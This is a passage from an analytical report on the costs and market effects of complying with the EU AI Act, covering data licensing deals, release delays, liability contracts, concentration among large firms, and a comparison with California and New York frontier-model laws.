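The gap between €10,000 and €400,000 probably reflects what companies already have in place. The Future Society cites estimates from the same 2021 impact assessment of about €330,000 for a quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation. A medical device maker already has a quality management system and pays only for additions, while a start-up with no written procedures has to build everything.

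In 2021, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost all providers of high-risk systems together €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. In 2025 it added 34 per cent to account for the lack of harmonised standards. That percentage comes from a survey with 44 responses, in which many companies could not give a figure.

The Commission expected its Omnibus proposal to save €297 million to €433 million a year. About €223 million of this would come from freeing companies from the duty to train their staff in using AI, at an assumed €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies. But the final law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, still requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, so the real saving will be smaller.

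Official estimates can also be too low. California estimated that a risk assessment rule would require 120 hours of work in the first year. AEI, an American think tank, compared this figure with answers from language models told to act as compliance officers, and two of the models produced estimates of 400 to 580 hours. This is weak evidence because nobody measured the actual hours, but it shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions.

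The Future Society at least states the assumptions behind its estimate of compliance costs for models. It assumes that five extra people work on internal tests for three months or more, outside evaluators charge $3,000 a day, and documentation and quality management cost a flat €360,000. It estimates that a model trained with 100 times as much compute costs about 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance, while the investment grows from €61 million to €2 billion. Compliance costs therefore fall from 1.34 to 0.07 per cent of the investment.

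These percentages are probably too low for large models. The Future Society counts the full price of the chips, although a company can reuse them for its next model. It assumes an investment of €457 million for GPT-4, whereas *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million for the training run. Compliance would cost 2.7 per cent of that smaller figure, instead of 0.22 per cent of the investment. The estimate also leaves out security and monitoring after release, and it follows a 2023 parliamentary draft that the final Act replaced. That draft was stricter on small models than the law is now, since it required evaluations from every developer.

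### Who bears the larger share

The calculation below applies the present rules, with assumed prices rather than any company's accounts. A chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for €2 an hour, so

cost of the final training run = operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × €2

The duties that apply to every general-purpose model require two people at €250,000 each, or €0.5 million a year. The additional duties for models with systemic risk require 20 more people at the same rate and €1 million for outside evaluators, which adds €6 million a year.

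| Model | Operations | Final training run | Compliance in a year | Compliance as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^24 | €1.4m | €0.5m | 36% |
| Just below the threshold | 9 × 10^24 | €12.5m | €0.5m | 4% |
| Just above the threshold | 1.2 × 10^25 | €16.7m | €6.5m | 39% |
| Frontier | 5 × 10^26 | €694m | €6.5m | 0.9% |

The two models in the middle of the table are from the earlier example and have 100 billion parameters and either 15 or 20 trillion training tokens. The extra five trillion tokens cost about €4 million in computing, but crossing the threshold adds €6 million a year in compliance costs. This gives a company a reason to stop training before it reaches the threshold. A frontier developer will need a larger team than the table assumes, but even if compliance cost five times as much, its share would stay below 5 per cent.

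All the shares in the table would be smaller if it included failed experiments and researchers' salaries. Epoch AI, which tracks the cost of AI development, found in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing frontier models. Small developers can also manage with fewer than two full-time staff, especially if the open-source exemption applies. A company just above the threshold can use the Code's lighter procedure if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment. The relative burden is still heaviest for companies that have just reached the systemic-risk tier, because their fixed costs are nearly as high as the leaders'.

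### Paid licensing of data

Compliance could also change how developers obtain data and earn money. Most of the expected changes have not happened yet or have causes other than compliance.

| Possible change | Observed by December 2026 | Only predicted |
|---|---|---|
| More paid licensing | More deals, increasingly for live content | That the AI Act will drive them |
| More user and synthetic data | Developers use both | That the Act will increase their share |
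| Delayed releases in the EU | Delays linked to privacy law, competition law and US export controls | Delays caused by the AI Act |
| Records sold as a feature | Some models trained only on licensed data | That customers will pay more for full records |
| Contracts that move liability | Promises to cover customers' copyright claims | Hard bargaining over duties for high-risk systems |
| Market concentration | Few companies can afford frontier training | That compliance will reduce their number further |

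The market for licences is growing. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 public deals by June, and the same tracker had reached 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). News Corp signed with Meta for up to $50 million a year, according to Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), while OpenAI's deals with two Indian newspaper groups may be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. In November Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026). Condé Nast's agreement with Meta followed at the end of the month, according to Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026).

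The timing suggests that the AI Act did not start this growth. Media and the Machine counted 12 deals in 2023 and 28 in 2024, before the Act's duties for models applied. The number dipped in 2025, when those duties took effect, and the newsletter projected 36 for 2026.

Lawsuits better explain the licensing deals. OpenAI and others signed deals "in part to avoid litigation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement. The New York Times is doing both, suing OpenAI while licensing its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

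The largest settlement gives a more limited reason to buy licences. Anthropic will pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books (Fortune, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026), or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Bloomberg Government that the company should have bought the books, at about $20 each. If he is right, the main lesson for developers is to obtain lawful copies and keep the receipts. The case arose under US law and did not involve the AI Act.

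Developers are also changing what they buy. Media and the Machine counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Under these deals, a chatbot can look up current articles while it answers. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo has become the first customer of a collective scheme that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their content. The AI Act's public summary doesn't cover documents that a model only retrieves, so much of the new money goes to content that developers don't have to include in the summary.

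The Act could still make licensing more attractive later. A developer that licenses an archive only has to tick a box in the summary, whereas one that crawls websites has to name the largest sites. The European Parliament wants developers to list every protected work they used. If that became law, licensing a whole archive could be cheaper than tracing and defending each item. But a licence doesn't guarantee that the origin of each work is documented, because a publisher may not own everything in its archive.

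### User data and synthetic data

Developers can also avoid disclosing websites by training on their own users' conversations or on text from other models. OpenAI reports using both for GPT-5.5, but that doesn't show a shift toward them, since developers used both before the Act and the summaries give no amounts to compare from year to year.

Several things limit a shift away from crawled text. Users can object under the GDPR to training on their data, and many business customers forbid it by contract. Synthetic data brings its own disclosure duties. Where user data does replace crawled text, companies with hundreds of millions of users gain most, and a new competitor can't buy equivalent data.

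### Releases in the EU

A developer could postpone a European release until its paperwork is ready, or stay out of the EU. Companies have done both with AI products, but usually because of laws other than the AI Act. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in Europe, citing the Digital Markets Act. Meta paused its assistant the same year after Ireland's data protection authority objected to training on users' posts.

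Two restrictions on access to Anthropic's models in 2026 arose outside the AI Act. In April, when Mythos was reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, Anthropic restricted the model. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Their access returned on 1 July.

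No developer appears to have withheld a whole model from the EU in 2026 and named the AI Act as the reason. Companies released models first and published their training-content summaries late or not at all, which suggests that the summary requirement did not hold up those releases. They ran little risk before fines became possible in August, so the next year will be a better test of whether the Act keeps models out of the EU.

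### Records and liability in customer contracts

A company that builds a high-risk product needs evidence about the model inside it. The law requires the model's developer to supply some of this evidence, but the developer could charge for extras such as bias tests in Portuguese, a model version that stays fixed for three years, or access to older documentation. If bringing a hiring tool into compliance costs $600,000, as the German estimate suggests, a package that cuts that by a tenth is worth up to $60,000 to the tool's maker.

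The claim that customers will pay for compliance is still a prediction. The Future Society argues that compliance improves a developer's reputation and its access to business customers, and the Commission describes it as a competitive advantage, but neither gives sales figures. Bria AI already markets image models trained only on licensed data, but its customers probably care more about avoiding copyright claims than about the AI Act. Demand may grow as the December 2027 deadline for hiring tools approaches.

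Contracts also settle who pays when something goes wrong. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers. They made these promises before the Act's duties applied, so the pressure again came first from litigation. The Act is more closely tied to bargaining over high-risk systems, because a developer that clearly forbids high-risk uses owes the customer no help under one part of Article 25.

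Suppose the maker of a hiring tool pays a model developer €200,000 a year under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a flaw in the model leads to €1 million in claims, the maker can recover at most €200,000 from the developer. A larger customer could negotiate a higher limit, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms. The parties can agree who reimburses whom, but they can't transfer their legal duties, so the AI Office would still fine the model's provider for a faulty summary.

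The EU's revised product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data can claim against the manufacturer and, in some cases, the maker of a defective component. A contract can't take that right away. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective, which gives developers another reason to keep good records. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, so a job applicant alleging it would need to rely on other law.

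### Concentration among large firms

Fixed compliance costs favour large companies, and experience with the GDPR gives some support to this concern. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper that found the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave Google's app store. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports a similar argument from the Draghi report on EU competitiveness, that accumulated rules create barriers to market entry.

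The comparison with apps has limits because the GDPR applied to hobby programmers as well as corporations, whereas the AI Act applies its most expensive model duties only to companies that can pay for more than 10^25 operations. Computing costs already exclude nearly everyone else. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

Licences may be a greater barrier than compliance staff. News Corp's deal with Meta alone is worth several times the €6.5 million a year in the table above. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that $3,000 per work was manageable for Anthropic but might be harder for smaller firms to manage. If courts or legislators require more licences, copyright could concentrate the market more than the AI Act's documentation requirements do.

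The Omnibus gives smaller companies a little relief. It extends simplified documentation for high-risk systems to *small mid-caps*, firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises. The Commission expected this to save each affected company about €2,000, which is far less help than a company that has just crossed the compute threshold needs.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to reduce the burden of compliance. Models can already run safety tests and attack other models to find weaknesses, and they may later draft reports and track changes in the law. O'Keefe and Frazier propose rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This could help small developers, since software costs less than a team of lawyers. But it would delay protection until someone decided the software was good enough, and companies would still need people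 to check its work and take responsibility for it.

### What California and New York require

A developer can use many of the same records in the United States. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
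|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Models above 10^26 operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | The same |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, with rights and society also considered | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control | The same |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
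| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer discloses whether it used any | The same |
| Summary of training data | Required | Not in this law | Not in this law |

A company can use the same safety framework, test results, security measures and incident log for all three laws. If a security breach is reportable under all three, a company that detects it on 1 March has to report it in New York by 4 March, to the AI Office by 6 March and in California by 16 March. It makes sense to build one log that can be ready by the earliest deadline and is detailed enough for the EU report.

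But the same event often won't qualify under every law. The state laws reserve "catastrophic risk" for cases such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts a single death or a breach of fundamental rights. CSIS reports that US laws generally require developers to keep records for the model's life plus five years, whereas the EU rules require ten years. Illinois's SB 315 is stricter than the Code on third-party evaluation, which it makes mandatory.

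The number of models covered differs as well. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 more above 10^25. Both counts are probably too low, because many developers no longer disclose their compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to the two states' large-developer rules.

### Whether EU documentation becomes the worldwide default

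The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, often because companies find one global standard cheaper than several. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has a clear reason to keep a single set of documentation for it.

CSIS doubts that this explains the similar safety rules. A 2023 US executive order set an influential compute threshold before the EU had finished the AI Act. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups then helped shape the rules in both the US and the EU. Much of the Code also came from frameworks that companies had already published. On safety, the EU seems to have made a shared practice more detailed and binding.

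Training data is a better test, because the EU requires much more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. California's separate AB 2013 requires a summary of training data, but no comparable US law requires developers to list the top 10 per cent of crawled domains. Given the missing domain lists, the EU hasn't yet established that standard within its own borders. The summaries do have some effect abroad, because a newspaper publisher in Brazil, for example, can read them too.

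US politics could weaken the shared baseline. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. If Congress did so without adopting similar safety duties, developers would keep many of these records mainly to comply with EU law.
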